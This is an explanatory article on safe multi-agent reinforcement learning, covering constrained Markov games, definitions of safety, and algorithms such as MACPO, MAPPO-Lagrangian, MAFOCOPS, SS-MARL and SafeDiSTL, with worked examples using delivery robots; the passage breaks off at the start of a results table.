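# Safe multi-agent reinforcement learning: the main methods and how they have been tested

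## What safety means when several agents learn together

Safe multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that trains several agents at once to do a task while keeping them out of dangerous states, such as collisions. The agents are typically machines that share a space, such as warehouse robots, drones, or cars on the same road. The field grew out of multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), which studies how agents learn when the result of each one's actions depends on the others, and safe reinforcement learning, which studies how to limit what a learning agent does. Researchers in both fields use "safe" for several different properties, so a claim of safety means little unless the reader knows which property it refers to.

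In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At every time step it observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. It is now usually a neural network, and training adjusts it to increase the total reward. This total is usually discounted, meaning that a reward $t$ steps from now is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. An episode is one run of the task from start to finish.

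Suppose a small delivery robot has to cross a room to the opposite door. Its state is its position and speed, its actions are steering and speed commands, and its reward is the distance it gains towards the door. If three such robots head for different doors and their paths cross in the middle, this becomes a MARL problem. Zhou, Liu and Tang (2023) explain in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that the next state and the reward in such problems depend on the joint action, meaning what all the agents do at that step. Robot 1 may do exactly the same thing from the same spot twice, but arrive the first time and crash the second because robot 2 behaved differently.

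If safety is enforced by subtracting points for each collision, the result depends on the size of the penalty. Suppose hurrying through the centre earns a robot 10 points more than going round by the wall, but causes a collision one time in ten. With a penalty of 50 points per collision, the hurried route loses 5 points on average and still comes out 5 ahead, so training settles on it. With a penalty of 5,000, a robot that crashes often early in training may learn to stay where it started. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* that a weighted sum of reward and cost needs careful tuning and does not guarantee that the agent keeps within any limit. Most researchers therefore leave safety out of the reward and treat it as a separate cost with a budget.

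### The constrained Markov game

The standard model is the constrained Markov game. Gu, Kuba and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*, define it as the tuple

$$\langle \mathcal{N}, \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, p, \rho^0, \gamma, R, C, c \rangle$$

and for the three robots its parts are as follows:

- $\mathcal{N} = \{1, \dots, n\}$ is the set of agents, here robots 1, 2 and 3.
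- $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states. A state holds the positions and speeds of all three robots.
- $\mathcal{A} = \mathcal{A}^1 \times \dots \times \mathcal{A}^n$ is the set of joint actions, one command from each robot.
- $p$ gives the probability of each next state for a given state and joint action, and $\rho^0$ the probability of each starting state.
- $\gamma$ is the discount factor.
- $R$ is the team reward, for instance the distance that the three robots gain between them.
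- $C$ holds the cost functions and $c$ the budgets. Agent $i$ has one or more costs $C^i_j$, each with its own limit $c^i_j$.

One cost per robot is enough here: 1 for every time step in which the robot touches another, and 0 otherwise. The aim is to find the joint policy $\pi$ (the policies of all agents together) that maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)\Big]$$

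subject to, for every agent $i$ and every cost $j$,

$$J^i_j(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t C^i_j(s_t, a^i_t)\Big] \le c^i_j .$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over all possible episodes, which can differ because the starting positions, the policies and the environment may all involve chance. A joint policy is feasible if it meets every limit. The theory assumes that at least one feasible policy exists. This holds in the room example, because three robots that start apart and never move have a cost of zero.

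In this version, robot 1's cost depends only on the state and its own action. The other robots' actions affect that cost later, by changing the next state. Gu and colleagues justify this choice with the example of a car that runs a red light. The other cars may be in no immediate danger of hitting a pedestrian, but the resulting traffic may soon cause hazards. In *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and in the survey by Kushwaha and colleagues, each agent's cost depends on the joint action, so robot 1's cost can rise in the same step that robot 2 swerves. *SafeDiSTL* (2026) has a cooperative variant with one cost for the whole team and one budget per episode.

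These choices affect how a result should be interpreted. With three robots, a budget of 25 each permits a team total of 75, three times what a shared budget of 25 permits. One contact between two robots adds 2 to the sum of the individual costs, because each robot incurs a cost of 1, but it may add only 1 to a shared cost that counts contacts.

Discounting can also let a robot meet its safety budget even if it ends up permanently jammed against another. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a cost of 1 at every step for ever adds up to $1/(1-\gamma) = 100$. If a robot incurs no cost for 138 steps and then stays jammed for ever, its discounted cost is $100 \times 0.99^{138}$, or just under 25, which meets a budget of 25. The examples below therefore use the plain total over an episode of 1,000 steps, which is easier to interpret.

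### Centralised training, decentralised execution

In a simulator, the designer can record the positions and commands of all three robots, but on a real floor each robot may have only its own sensors. The usual compromise is centralised training with decentralised execution, in which training may use everyone's information but each agent afterwards acts on its own observations. Zhou and colleagues describe an early example, the algorithm MADDPG, which takes account of what the other agents do during training. For the robots, this could mean training with a critic, an auxiliary network that estimates how good an action is, using all three robots' positions and commands as input. Each robot's policy would use only that robot's laser scan. After training, the designers would discard the critic and load one policy onto each robot.

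A central computer could instead keep controlling all the robots after training, but it would need a reliable link to each one, and the number of joint actions it must choose among would grow exponentially with the number of robots. With five possible commands per robot, three robots have 125 joint actions and twenty have about 95 trillion. Alternatively, each robot could learn alone, treating the others as part of its environment. Zhou and colleagues report that independent learning can work well in simple systems but has trouble converging on complex tasks.

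Acting on separate observations has a price for safety. In symbols, the joint policy becomes a product,

$$\pi(\mathbf{a} \mid o) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi^i(a^i \mid o^i),$$

where $o^i$ is what agent $i$ observes. Once the observations are fixed, the agents' random choices are independent. Imagine robots 1 and 2 meeting head-on in a narrow gap, each swerving towards the window or towards the wall with equal probability. They pick the same side half the time, and no amount of individual care changes that. They need a convention, such as always keeping right, and centralised training is where they can acquire it. A pillar between two robots is a different problem, since neither has the information it would need to keep its distance. Kushwaha and colleagues note that no single agent can evaluate a global constraint, such as a minimum distance between any two drones, on its own. The formal game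 of Gu and colleagues gives every policy the full state as input, which is more than a robot with a laser scanner has.

### Three meanings of "safe"

The formulas above use an expected-cost constraint, which requires the average total cost over many episodes to stay within the budget. Suppose the budget is 25 and the robots run ten episodes. They never touch in nine of them, but in the tenth, one robot jams against another for 200 steps and incurs a cost of 200. The average is 200/10 = 20, so the policy satisfies the constraint.

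A budget on average cost does restrict how often bad episodes can happen. Costs are never negative, so under a budget of 25, at most one in eight episodes (25/200) can cost 200 or more. But the budget does not cap the cost of any particular episode, and the best policy may even exceed it in some episodes. According to a classical result by Eitan Altman, which Kushwaha and colleagues summarise, an optimal policy under such constraints may have to choose at random. If a fast route costs 50 and a slow one costs 0, a robot that tosses a coin between them averages exactly 25, its whole budget, but half of its episodes cost twice that.

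A state-wise constraint must hold at every moment of every episode. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, write it as $c^j_k(\mathbf{x}_k, \mathbf{u}_k, \mathbf{w}_k) \le 0$ for every time step $k$ and every constraint $j$, where $\mathbf{x}$ is the state, $\mathbf{u}$ the control input and $\mathbf{w}$ the noise. If the robots must never make contact, an episode with one step of contact fails, just as the episode with 200 does. An expected-cost limit, by contrast, is a single inequality, and a common way to enforce it is to learn a single penalty weight. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one weight is poorly suited to state-wise limits because it applies equally to every state. The empty corner of the room would get the same weight as the crowded centre. Many researchers enforce state-wise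 limits from outside the policy, using either a shield (a monitor that replaces unsafe actions) or a control barrier function, which is non-negative on the safe set and limits how fast the system may approach its edge.

If costs are never negative, a policy that meets an average cost budget of zero has zero cost in every episode, apart from events of probability zero. But Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022) warn in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a bound of zero may lead to very poor reward. The learner also estimates the average from a finite sample of episodes, so a policy with no costs in that sample may still incur them later.

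The third meaning is a bounded probability of violation, but papers differ on what the probability covers. Brunke and colleagues require the constraint to hold at each time step with probability at least $p$. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires the system to stay inside the safe set for the whole run with probability at least $1-\delta$. If each step were safe with probability 99.9%, independently of the others, a run of 1,000 steps would be safe throughout only about 37% of the time. Another version requires the total cost to stay below the budget with a given probability, which allows some contact even in episodes that stay within the budget.

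The table compares four policies for the robots. The probability limit in the last column allows at most 5% of episodes to contain any contact.

| Cost per episode | Average cost | Expected cost at most 25 | No contact in any state | Contact in at most 5% of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 in one episode out of ten, otherwise 0 | 20 | pass | fail | fail (10%) |
| 24 in every episode | 24 | pass | fail | fail (100%) |
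| 1,000 in one episode out of 25, otherwise 0 | 40 | fail | fail | pass (4%) |
| 0 in every episode | 0 | pass | pass | pass |

A policy can pass the expected-cost test and fail the probability test, or the reverse. But if an episode ends at the first contact and that contact has a cost of 1, the undiscounted expected cost equals the probability of a collision, so a budget of 0.001 allows a collision in at most one episode in a thousand. Kushwaha and colleagues describe this method and note that discounting makes the match inexact. They also list conditional value-at-risk, which averages the cost over the worst few per cent of episodes. If one episode in ten has a 200-step jam, the average over the worst tenth is 200, ten times the overall average.

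The appropriate definition depends on the consequences of a violation. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends, as a rule of thumb, hard constraints where a single violation is catastrophic, as in a car crash, and soft ones for preferences, for recoverable errors such as going slightly too fast, or for exploration in simulation. Hard constraints need an accurate model of the system and tend to make it overcautious. Soft ones need no explicit model, because the agent learns about danger from experience, and they account for most safe reinforcement learning research, according to the survey *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Brunke and colleagues point out that engineers often combine hard limits on the motor commands with soft limits on the state.

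Whichever definition researchers choose, someone must first decide what counts as unsafe. If the cost function assigns 1 to contact and 0 to everything else, a near miss at full speed adds nothing to the total, so a policy can satisfy all three definitions while producing frequent near misses.

Test runs can easily give at least a rough estimate of an average, but they cannot prove a state-wise claim, because no number of clean episodes shows that the next one will be clean. If 3,000 independent test episodes pass without a collision, one can say with 95% confidence that the collision rate is below about 0.1%. With only ten clean episodes, the same confidence level allows a rate of up to about 26%. A claim that collisions will never happen therefore has to rest on a mathematical argument about the system, and it is only as reliable as the assumptions in that argument.

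### Safe while learning, or safe afterwards

None of these definitions specifies when the limit must hold. Suppose the robots train for 10,000 episodes and collide in 5% of them before they learn to avoid each other. The final policy is safe, but training has produced 500 collisions. In a simulator, those collisions only use computing time. On real machines, they mean repairs, and possibly injuries if people share the room. Brunke and colleagues therefore ask for safety both during learning and in the final policy.

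Safety is much harder to guarantee during training than in operation. An agent that starts with no knowledge has to make contact before it can learn to avoid it. Preventing this requires knowledge supplied in advance, and Kushwaha and colleagues name two typical forms: assumptions about how the system moves, and an initial policy that is already safe. The review of Lyapunov and barrier functions recommends soft penalties while the agents learn and a hard filter on their actions when they operate. The agents learn faster this way, but the machines then depend on the filter for as long as they run.

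What a claim about safety during training means depends on how safety is defined. Gu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, an idealised form of their algorithm MACPO keeps the agents' expected costs within their limits after every policy update. Individual episodes during training can still exceed those limits.

A policy that is safe after training may not stay safe when conditions change. For example, a policy that is safe with three robots on a dry floor may be unsafe with four robots or on a wet floor. Kushwaha and colleagues list agents that join or leave, and changes in the dynamics, among the field's open problems.

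### Why more agents make safety harder

One can often tell whether an action is dangerous when a robot is alone in an empty room, but with three robots the same action may be harmless or disastrous depending on what the others do at that moment. Gu and colleagues give the example of two cars that both decide to cross an unprotected junction, each unaware of the other. Either car could have crossed safely alone. If a global cost were a sum of separate terms, $\sum_i C^i(s, a^i)$, each agent could limit its own term. Kushwaha and colleagues observe that many constraints do not split up in this way, such as collision avoidance, which depends on the agents' joint configuration. For the same reason, it is hard to assign blame. When robots 1 and 2 touch under a shared cost, robot 3 receives the same bad signal, even if it was standing by the wall.

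When several agents learn together, the environment does not follow fixed rules from any one agent's point of view, because the other agents' behaviour keeps changing. Suppose robot 2 gives way at the centre during the first thousand episodes, and robot 1 learns that driving straight through is safe. Robot 2 then learns that it gains time by speeding up. Robot 1's cost rises even though its policy has not changed, and what it learned about the centre is out of date. Most convergence theory for single agents assumes that the environment's rules are fixed.

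The number of possible collisions also grows with the number of agents, since a group of $n$ agents contains $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. Three robots have 3 pairs, and twenty have 190. If each pair collides in 0.1% of episodes, independently of the other pairs, the chance of at least one collision in an episode is $1 - 0.999^{3}$, or about 0.3%, with three robots, and $1 - 0.999^{190}$, or about 17%, with twenty. To bring the chance down to 0.3% with twenty robots, each pair would have to collide about 63 times less often.

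The 17% assumes that collisions are independent, but they cluster, since one crash blocks the way and causes others. Clustering would lower the figure. At a rate of 0.1% per pair, it cannot exceed $190 \times 0.1\%$, or 19%, however the collisions are related. Assuming that the rate stays at 0.1% is probably more optimistic than assuming independence, because twenty robots in a room of the same size have much less space to avoid each other. A test with three agents is therefore weak evidence about safety with twenty, even when each agent's policy is the same.

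So far the three robots have been a team. If one company owns them all, they can share one reward, and all three benefit when robot 1 takes a detour to let the others through. If three companies own one robot each, every robot has its own reward, and robot 1 gains nothing from the detour, although the ban on collisions still applies to all. Kushwaha and colleagues report that most existing work on safe MARL deals with cooperative teams. In competitive settings there is no single total reward to maximise, so researchers look for a generalised Nash equilibrium. This is a set of policies where each agent's allowed choices depend on the others' and no agent can gain by changing only its own policy.

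## Limits on expected cost: MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian

When all the agents share one reward, designers can build the cost limit into the learning rule, so that each policy update should raise the reward without pushing the expected cost over the limit. Gu and colleagues developed two such algorithms for the constrained Markov game. Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation (MACPO) checks every update against the limit. MAPPO-Lagrangian subtracts a weighted cost from the reward and adjusts the weight during training.

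MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian build on two earlier results. In 2017, Joshua Achiam and colleagues published constrained policy optimisation, which keeps a single agent's estimated cost within a limit at each update. In 2021, Jakub Kuba and colleagues proved that a team's expected reward never falls if its agents update one after another in small enough steps, each accounting for the earlier updates.

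### One MACPO update, step by step

In each training round, the three delivery robots first act with their current policies while the algorithm records states, actions, rewards and costs. The algorithm uses these records to estimate reward and cost advantages. The reward advantage of an action is how much the team's future reward would rise, on average, if a robot took that action now instead of following its current policy. The cost advantage is the corresponding change in the robot's own future cost.

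The algorithm then draws a random order and updates the robots one at a time. Take again the two robots that meet in the narrow gap and swerve towards the window or the wall at random. If both learned from the same records at once, both might shift towards the window and collide more often than before. In MACPO, robot 1 goes first. If its update raises its probability of choosing the window from 0.5 to 0.6, robot 2's calculation multiplies the recorded advantages by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 wherever robot 1 chose the window, and by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 wherever it chose the wall. The wall now has the higher estimated reward for robot 2. An identity justifies this procedure: the advantage of a joint action equals a sum with one term per agent,

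$$A(s, \mathbf{a}) = \sum_{h=1}^{n} A^{i_h}\big(s, a^{i_1}, \dots, a^{i_{h-1}}, a^{i_h}\big),$$

where each term takes the actions of the earlier agents as given. If every agent makes its own term positive, the sum is positive too.

When its turn comes, an agent changes the parameters $\theta$ of its neural network by solving

$$\max_{\theta}\; g^{\top}(\theta - \theta_k) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d + b^{\top}(\theta - \theta_k) \le 0, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - \theta_k)^{\top} H (\theta - \theta_k) \le \delta .$$

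Here $\theta_k$ denotes the current parameters, $g$ is the gradient of the estimated reward, $b$ is the gradient of the estimated cost, and $d$ is the current cost minus the budget. The last inequality is the trust region, which limits how far the new policy may move from the old one, because estimates from the old policy's records become unreliable as the two policies grow more different. The distance between them is measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. The matrix $H$ describes how this distance depends on the parameters.

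Suppose a policy has only two parameters, $H$ is the identity matrix and $\delta = 0.125$, so the step can be at most 0.5 long. Let $g = (3, 4)$ and $b = (10, 0)$, so only the first parameter affects cost. The current cost is 23 and the budget is 25, so $d = -2$. The best step for reward alone would be (0.3, 0.4), but this would raise the estimated cost by 3, to 26. The budget therefore limits the increase in the first parameter to 0.2. The agent uses the rest of its step on the second parameter, moving by (0.2, 0.46). The estimated reward rises by 2.43 instead of 2.5, and the estimated cost is exactly 25.

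If the current cost were 32, no permitted step could reach the budget, because a step of length 0.5 lowers the estimated cost by at most 5. MACPO would then take a recovery step, moving in the direction that reduces cost fastest within the trust region, regardless of the reward. Here the step is (−0.5, 0), which lowers the estimated cost to 27 and reduces the estimated reward by 1.5. The recovery formula covers one cost per agent.

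The linear estimates of reward and cost can be wrong even for small steps. MACPO therefore tests each proposed step on the recorded data and shortens it until the estimated reward improves and the estimated cost meets the limit.

### What the theorem promises

The theory behind MACPO concerns an idealised version of this procedure. It starts from a bound on how much agent $i$'s cost can rise when the whole team changes its policies from $\pi$ to $\bar\pi$:

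$$J^i_j(\bar\pi) \le J^i_j(\pi) + L^i_{j,\pi}(\bar\pi^i) + \nu^i_j \sum_{h=1}^{n} D^{\max}_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^h, \bar\pi^h), \qquad \nu^i_j = \frac{4\gamma \max |A^i_j|}{(1-\gamma)^2} .$$

The term $L$ is the change in cost estimated from the agent's own new policy. The last term covers everything the estimate leaves out, including the other agents' changes. $D^{\max}_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures the distance between two policies in the state where they differ most. Robot 1 can therefore stay within its cost limit without knowing how robots 2 and 3 will change, as long as all three change very little.

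Gu and colleagues prove that the idealised procedure keeps expected costs within their budgets and never lowers the team's expected reward from one round to the next. The proof assumes that the algorithm knows the exact advantage of every joint action in every state and can compute the largest policy difference over all states. It also needs a starting policy that meets all the limits. If another agent's cost exceeds its budget at the start, the formula for the first agent's permitted step gives a negative number, so no update qualifies. The pseudocode nevertheless allows unsafe starting policies, and the practical algorithm relies on recovery steps to bring them within the limits.

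The theorem allows only small policy changes because the constant $\nu$ is large. With $\gamma = 0.99$, and if no action changes the expected cost by more than 1, $\nu$ is 39,600. If an agent's cost is 5 below its budget, the theorem then allows a total policy change of only 5/39,600, or about 0.00013, across the whole team. In their simulated locomotion tasks, Gu and colleagues allow each agent a change of 0.0065, about 50 times as much, measured as an average over visited states instead of a maximum over all states. The theorem explains the design of MACPO, but it does not cover the updates used in the experiments.

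### MAPPO-Lagrangian and the price of cost

MACPO's matrix $H$ has one row and one column for every parameter of the network, which makes its updates expensive. MAPPO-Lagrangian avoids the matrix. It extends MAPPO, a widely used algorithm for cooperative teams with a centralised critic, and replaces each action's reward advantage by

$$A^{\lambda} = A_R - \lambda A_C ,$$

where $A_R$ is the reward advantage, $A_C$ is the cost advantage and $\lambda \ge 0$ is the multiplier, or price. Actions with a positive combined advantage become more likely. In place of the trust region, the algorithm stops rewarding any change that moves the probability of an action by more than 20% from its old value.

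The standard rule for the multiplier, as given in *SafeDiSTL*, is

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda_k + \eta\,(J_C - d)\big),$$

where $J_C$ is the measured cost, $\eta$ is a step size and $d$ is now the budget itself. Suppose that $\lambda = 0.5$, $\eta = 0.02$, the robots' measured cost is 40 and the budget is 25. The new price is $0.5 + 0.02 \times 15 = 0.8$. Now consider a shortcut through the centre with a reward advantage of 6 and a cost advantage of 10. At the old price its combined advantage was $6 - 5 = 1$, so training made it more likely. At the new price it is $6 - 8 = -2$, so training makes it less likely. If the cost then falls to 20, the price drops to $0.8 - 0.02 \times 5 = 0.7$, and the shortcut's combined advantage is still negative, at −1.

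The Lagrange multiplier rises only after the cost exceeds the limit, so a policy can be unsafe for some time before the penalty is large enough to correct it. Gu and colleagues use a rule that also estimates how the latest policy change affects the cost. Their pseudocode resets each agent's multiplier to zero in every round and then makes five passes over the data. They concede that five may be too few to satisfy the constraint early in training. They also list a "Lagrangian coefficient" of 0.78, presumably the multiplier's initial value in their code. Later tests found that results depend heavily on this value.

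### The benchmarks and what they charge for

Gu and colleagues built two sets of simulated tasks because no public benchmark for safe MARL existed. Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo uses the physics simulator MuJoCo, and in most of its tasks each agent controls some of the joints of a single walking robot. In Ant 4x2, for example, four agents each control two joints of a four-legged robot. Safe Multi-Agent Robosuite does the same with robot arms that lift a block, stack objects or insert a peg into a hole. In the lifting and stacking tasks, the arm incurs a cost of 1 for each step in which its gripper comes within 2 cm of the table.

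A later benchmark, Safe Multi-Agent Isaac Gym, runs on graphics processors and simulates pairs of dexterous hands. In one task, the first hand passes an object to the second. In the other, the hands rotate two objects around each other. Zhao, Yang and colleagues tested the method from their NeurIPS 2023 paper, *Multi-Agent First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, on this benchmark and on Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo. The table gives the budgets that Gu and colleagues used in 2021 and Zhao and colleagues used in 2023.

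| Task | What costs 1 per time step | Budget, 2021 | Budget, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Body less than 1.8 m from a corridor wall, or robot topples | 0.2 | 50 (70 with eight agents) |
| ManyAgent Ant | The same | 1 (10 in an additional test) | 25 or 80, depending on the version |
| HalfCheetah | Body less than 9 m from a moving obstacle | 5 | 30 |
| Two-arm peg in hole | Peg enters a forbidden zone near the hole | 30 | not used |
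| Hand over | One finger of the first hand moves too far | not used | 15 |
| Hand reorientation | The same | not used | 110 |

The budget for Ant rose from 0.2 in 2021 to 50 in 2023, so "satisfies the constraint" means very different things in the two papers. Costs come in whole units, so without discounting, a budget of 0.2 means that at most one episode in five could contain a violation. A budget of 50 would allow the robot to spend 5% of a 1,000-step episode too close to the wall. Zhao and colleagues set their MuJoCo budgets at half the cost that ordinary MARL algorithms incur after a million samples, so the limit is looser for robots that behave worse without constraints, regardless of the actual harm.

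Most of these tasks also leave out collisions between agents, the main danger for the delivery robots, and instead test joint control of one machine. The agents in Ant are legs of one body, and they all incur the cost when that body approaches a wall. This cost depends on the body's position after the step, which all the legs determine together, whereas the formal model gives each agent a cost that depends only on the state and its own action.

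### Rewards and costs against unconstrained learners

Gu and colleagues compared MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian with three algorithms that ignore cost: MAPPO, IPPO (in which each agent learns independently) and HAPPO (which updates agents one after another, as MACPO does). They ran every experiment with five random seeds and published the results as curves. Both constrained algorithms brought the cost to zero or nearly zero on the MuJoCo and peg-in-hole tasks, while the unconstrained ones far exceeded the limits.

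The constrained algorithms started from unsafe policies, so they too incurred costs early in training. MACPO's cost fell more steadily, but MAPPO-Lagrangian usually earned more reward and even outperformed unconstrained MAPPO on the Ant tasks. Neither exceeded HAPPO's reward on any task, so the safety constraints did reduce reward relative to the strongest baseline. All the tests were in simulation.

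The 2023 experiments were less favourable to MAPPO-Lagrangian. Its performance depended so strongly on the multiplier settings that Zhao and colleagues had to choose different ones for different types of robot, with values between 0.38 and 0.59 in MuJoCo. In the simulated hand tasks, MAPPO-Lagrangian took longer than the other methods to meet the limit. On hand reorientation, its cost eventually dropped suddenly, and it lost much of its reward at the same time.

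### Averages estimated from sixteen episodes

The most serious objection to these methods is that they guarantee a limit only on the average cost, which still allows an occasional 200-step jam. The practical algorithms do not guarantee even that limit, because they have to estimate the average from samples. In the MuJoCo experiments, they have 16,000 time steps per round, or about 16 full episodes, to estimate it from.

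Suppose one episode in six has a 200-step jam. The true average cost is then 33, above the budget of 25. About 49% of 16-episode batches would have two jams or fewer, which gives an average cost of 25 or less. An algorithm that relied on a single batch alone would therefore conclude about half the time that the policy was within its budget. Critics trained on earlier rounds smooth the estimates somewhat but add their own errors. Rare, costly accidents are often the ones that matter most, and they are the hardest to estimate from small samples.

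*SafeDiSTL* lists sampling error, local approximations and the limited search for a step size as reasons why MACPO's practical updates cannot guarantee that individual runs are safe. According to the paper, MAPPO-Lagrangian's clipped updates do not inherit the theoretical bounds at all.

Other experiments confirm that the average cost can far exceed the limit. In *Scalable Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent System*, Du, Gou and Cai (2025) tested a version of MACPO with a memory network on a navigation task where each agent is allowed one collision per episode. Over 100 test episodes per team size, the variant in which all agents share one policy network had average costs of 7.72 with three agents, 23.52 with six and 38.20 with nine. These appear to be team totals, which would make the limits 3, 6 and 9 and the average costs 2.6 to 4.2 times the limit. In the tests with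 six or nine agents, this variant never got all the agents to their goals, so it had not learned the task either.

### Removing the matrix calculations

Zhao and colleagues attribute much of MACPO's trouble to its approximations. They argue that these often lead to updates that break the cost limit, so MACPO has to use training data for recovery steps. Their first-order method, MAFOCOPS, works in two stages and does not use the matrix $H$.

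In the first stage, the method calculates the best new policy without requiring that any neural network could represent it. With $\beta$ as a temperature that controls how sharply the policy favours good actions, and $\lambda$ as the price of cost, the solution is

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi_k(a \mid s)}{Z(s)} \exp\!\left(\frac{A_R(s,a) - \lambda A_C(s,a)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $\pi_k$ is the agent's current policy and $Z(s)$ scales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Suppose a robot currently hurries or waits with equal probability. Hurrying has a reward advantage of 2 and a cost advantage of 3, and waiting has −2 and −3. With $\beta = 2$ and a price of zero, the new probability of hurrying is 88%. With a price of 1, it is 27%.

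In the second stage, ordinary gradient steps train the robot's network to match these probabilities, and training stops early if the policy moves too far from the old one. The Lagrange multiplier follows the same kind of rule as in the worked example above, with an upper limit of 1.3 in the MuJoCo experiments, while the temperature stays fixed.

Zhao and colleagues describe the method as a hard constraint with an approximate upper bound on the worst violation. The bound allows a cost of up to

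$$c + \frac{2\gamma \max|A_C|}{(1-\gamma)^2} \sum_{l=1}^{n} \delta_l ,$$

where $\delta_l$ is the largest permitted policy change for agent $l$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a largest cost advantage of 1, and two agents with the paper's MuJoCo threshold of 0.0125 each, the bound permits the cost to exceed the budget by 495. The discounted cost can never be more than 100 if each step costs at most 1, so in this case the bound rules nothing out. The practical algorithm is also closer to MAPPO-Lagrangian than the label "hard" suggests, because a price that cannot go above 1.3 may be too low to deter an action with a high enough reward.

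The tests used ten million samples per MuJoCo task and five seeds. MAFOCOPS, MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian all met the looser 2023 cost budgets, and MAFOCOPS had the best overall reward. Averaged over four MuJoCo tasks, MAFOCOPS earned 84.5% of unconstrained HAPPO's reward and incurred 9.9% of its cost. It kept 96% of HAPPO's reward on Ant with two agents, but only 67% on HalfCheetah.

MAFOCOPS also trained faster than MACPO. With eight agents on Ant, it processed 115 frames per second to MACPO's 73, a gain of 58%, but with two agents on one version of ManyAgent Ant the gain was only 9%. Its safety was more sensitive to settings than its reward was. On the same version of ManyAgent Ant, raising the temperature from 1 to 5 increased the cost from 8% to 27% of HAPPO's but barely changed the reward. Zhao and colleagues did not test it on physical robots.

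### Larger teams with local views

A policy network with a fixed number of inputs, such as MACPO's, cannot accept the observations of a larger team. Du and colleagues' SS-MARL solves this by representing the scene as a graph whose nodes are agents, obstacles and goals. Edges link each agent to its goal and to whatever lies within its sensing or communication range.

A small network computes a message for each edge, using the two nodes and their relative position and velocity. Each agent then combines its incoming messages in a sum with learned weights. Repeating these steps brings in information from agents further away. The result has the same length however many neighbours the agent has, so a team of any size can use the same policy.

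SS-MARL keeps MACPO's sequential updates and extends the recovery step to agents with several cost limits. Limits that the agent meets get a weight of zero, and the others get weights that grow exponentially with the excess. If an agent is over one limit by 1 and another by 2, the weights are 27% and 73%.

Du and colleagues tested SS-MARL in a simple two-dimensional simulator, where each agent had to reach its own goal without collisions. They compared it with InforMARL, an earlier graph-based method that subtracts a penalty for collisions from the reward. The table shows averages over 100 test episodes, with costs again interpreted as team totals. An episode counts as a success if all agents reach their goals.

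| Agents | Team budget | SS-MARL cost | SS-MARL success | InforMARL cost | InforMARL success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.06 | 100% | 3.93 | 98% |
| 6 | 6 | 4.11 | 93% | 11.65 | 52% |
| 9 | 9 | 7.00 | 3% | 14.03 | 0% |

SS-MARL stayed within its budget at every team size, but with nine agents it almost never completed the task. In the table, all agents share one policy network. When each agent had its own network, the success rate with six agents was only 38%, so a good part of the improvement comes from sharing the network.

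The researchers also tested the policy trained with three agents on teams of up to 96, without further training. It succeeded in more than 90% of episodes, with fewer than five collisions per agent. Episodes in this test were twice as long, at 200 steps, which gave agents more time to arrive and may partly explain why 96 agents did so much better than nine. The area of the simulated world also grew in proportion to the team, which kept the space per agent the same, so the test shows that the policy works in larger worlds but gives little evidence about more crowded ones. A collision count near five per agent would also be far above the training budget of one, even allowing for the longer episodes.

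SS-MARL is the only method in this group that its developers also ran on real machines. They used vehicles whose Mecanum wheels let them move sideways, and describe the run as a check that the method is feasible on hardware. All the collision counts and success rates above come from simulation.

### One limit for the whole team

MACPO gives each agent its own cost, but some constraints apply to the team as a whole. If three robots carrying a heavy package hit a pillar with it, the team has violated its limit, but the collision alone does not show whose push was responsible. Assigning all three the same cost may teach them all to stop pushing, so the package is never delivered. *SafeDiSTL*, published in October 2026, divides the shared cost according to how strongly each robot's actions affected the violation.

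The designers write the constraint in Signal Temporal Logic, a formal language for requirements over time, such as "the package always stays clear of the obstacles". Each episode gets a robustness score, which is the smallest margin by which it met the requirement. If the score is negative, its size is the depth of the worst violation, and this is used as the episode's cost.

The method adds to this cost only when the violation reaches a new maximum, and only by the amount of the increase. If the package intrudes into the forbidden zone by 0, 2, 5 and 3 cm in successive steps, the added costs are 0, 2, 3 and 0, which sum to the maximum of 5. A long jam therefore adds no more to the total than a brief contact of the same depth, unlike in the benchmarks that add a cost for every step. The limit still applies to an average over episodes.

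To divide a step's team cost among the robots, the algorithm differentiates the robustness of the whole run with respect to each robot's action at that step. This requires a simulator whose equations of motion are differentiable. If the team cost is 3 and the sensitivities of three robots are 6, 3 and 1, their shares are 60%, 30% and 10%. Multiplying these shares of the cost by the number of robots gives individual costs of 5.4, 2.7 and 0.9, which average 3. Each robot learns from its own cost, while the Lagrange multiplier is updated using the undivided team cost.

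The experiments covered three simulated tasks with six training seeds each. In the transport task, three agents push a package past one, two or three obstacles. In the navigation task, four agents pass through two narrow openings and must stay close enough to communicate. For each method, the table gives the percentage of episodes that met the constraint and the percentage that both met it and reached the goal.

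| Task | MAPPO (no limit) | MACPO | MAPPO-Lagrangian | SafeDiSTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
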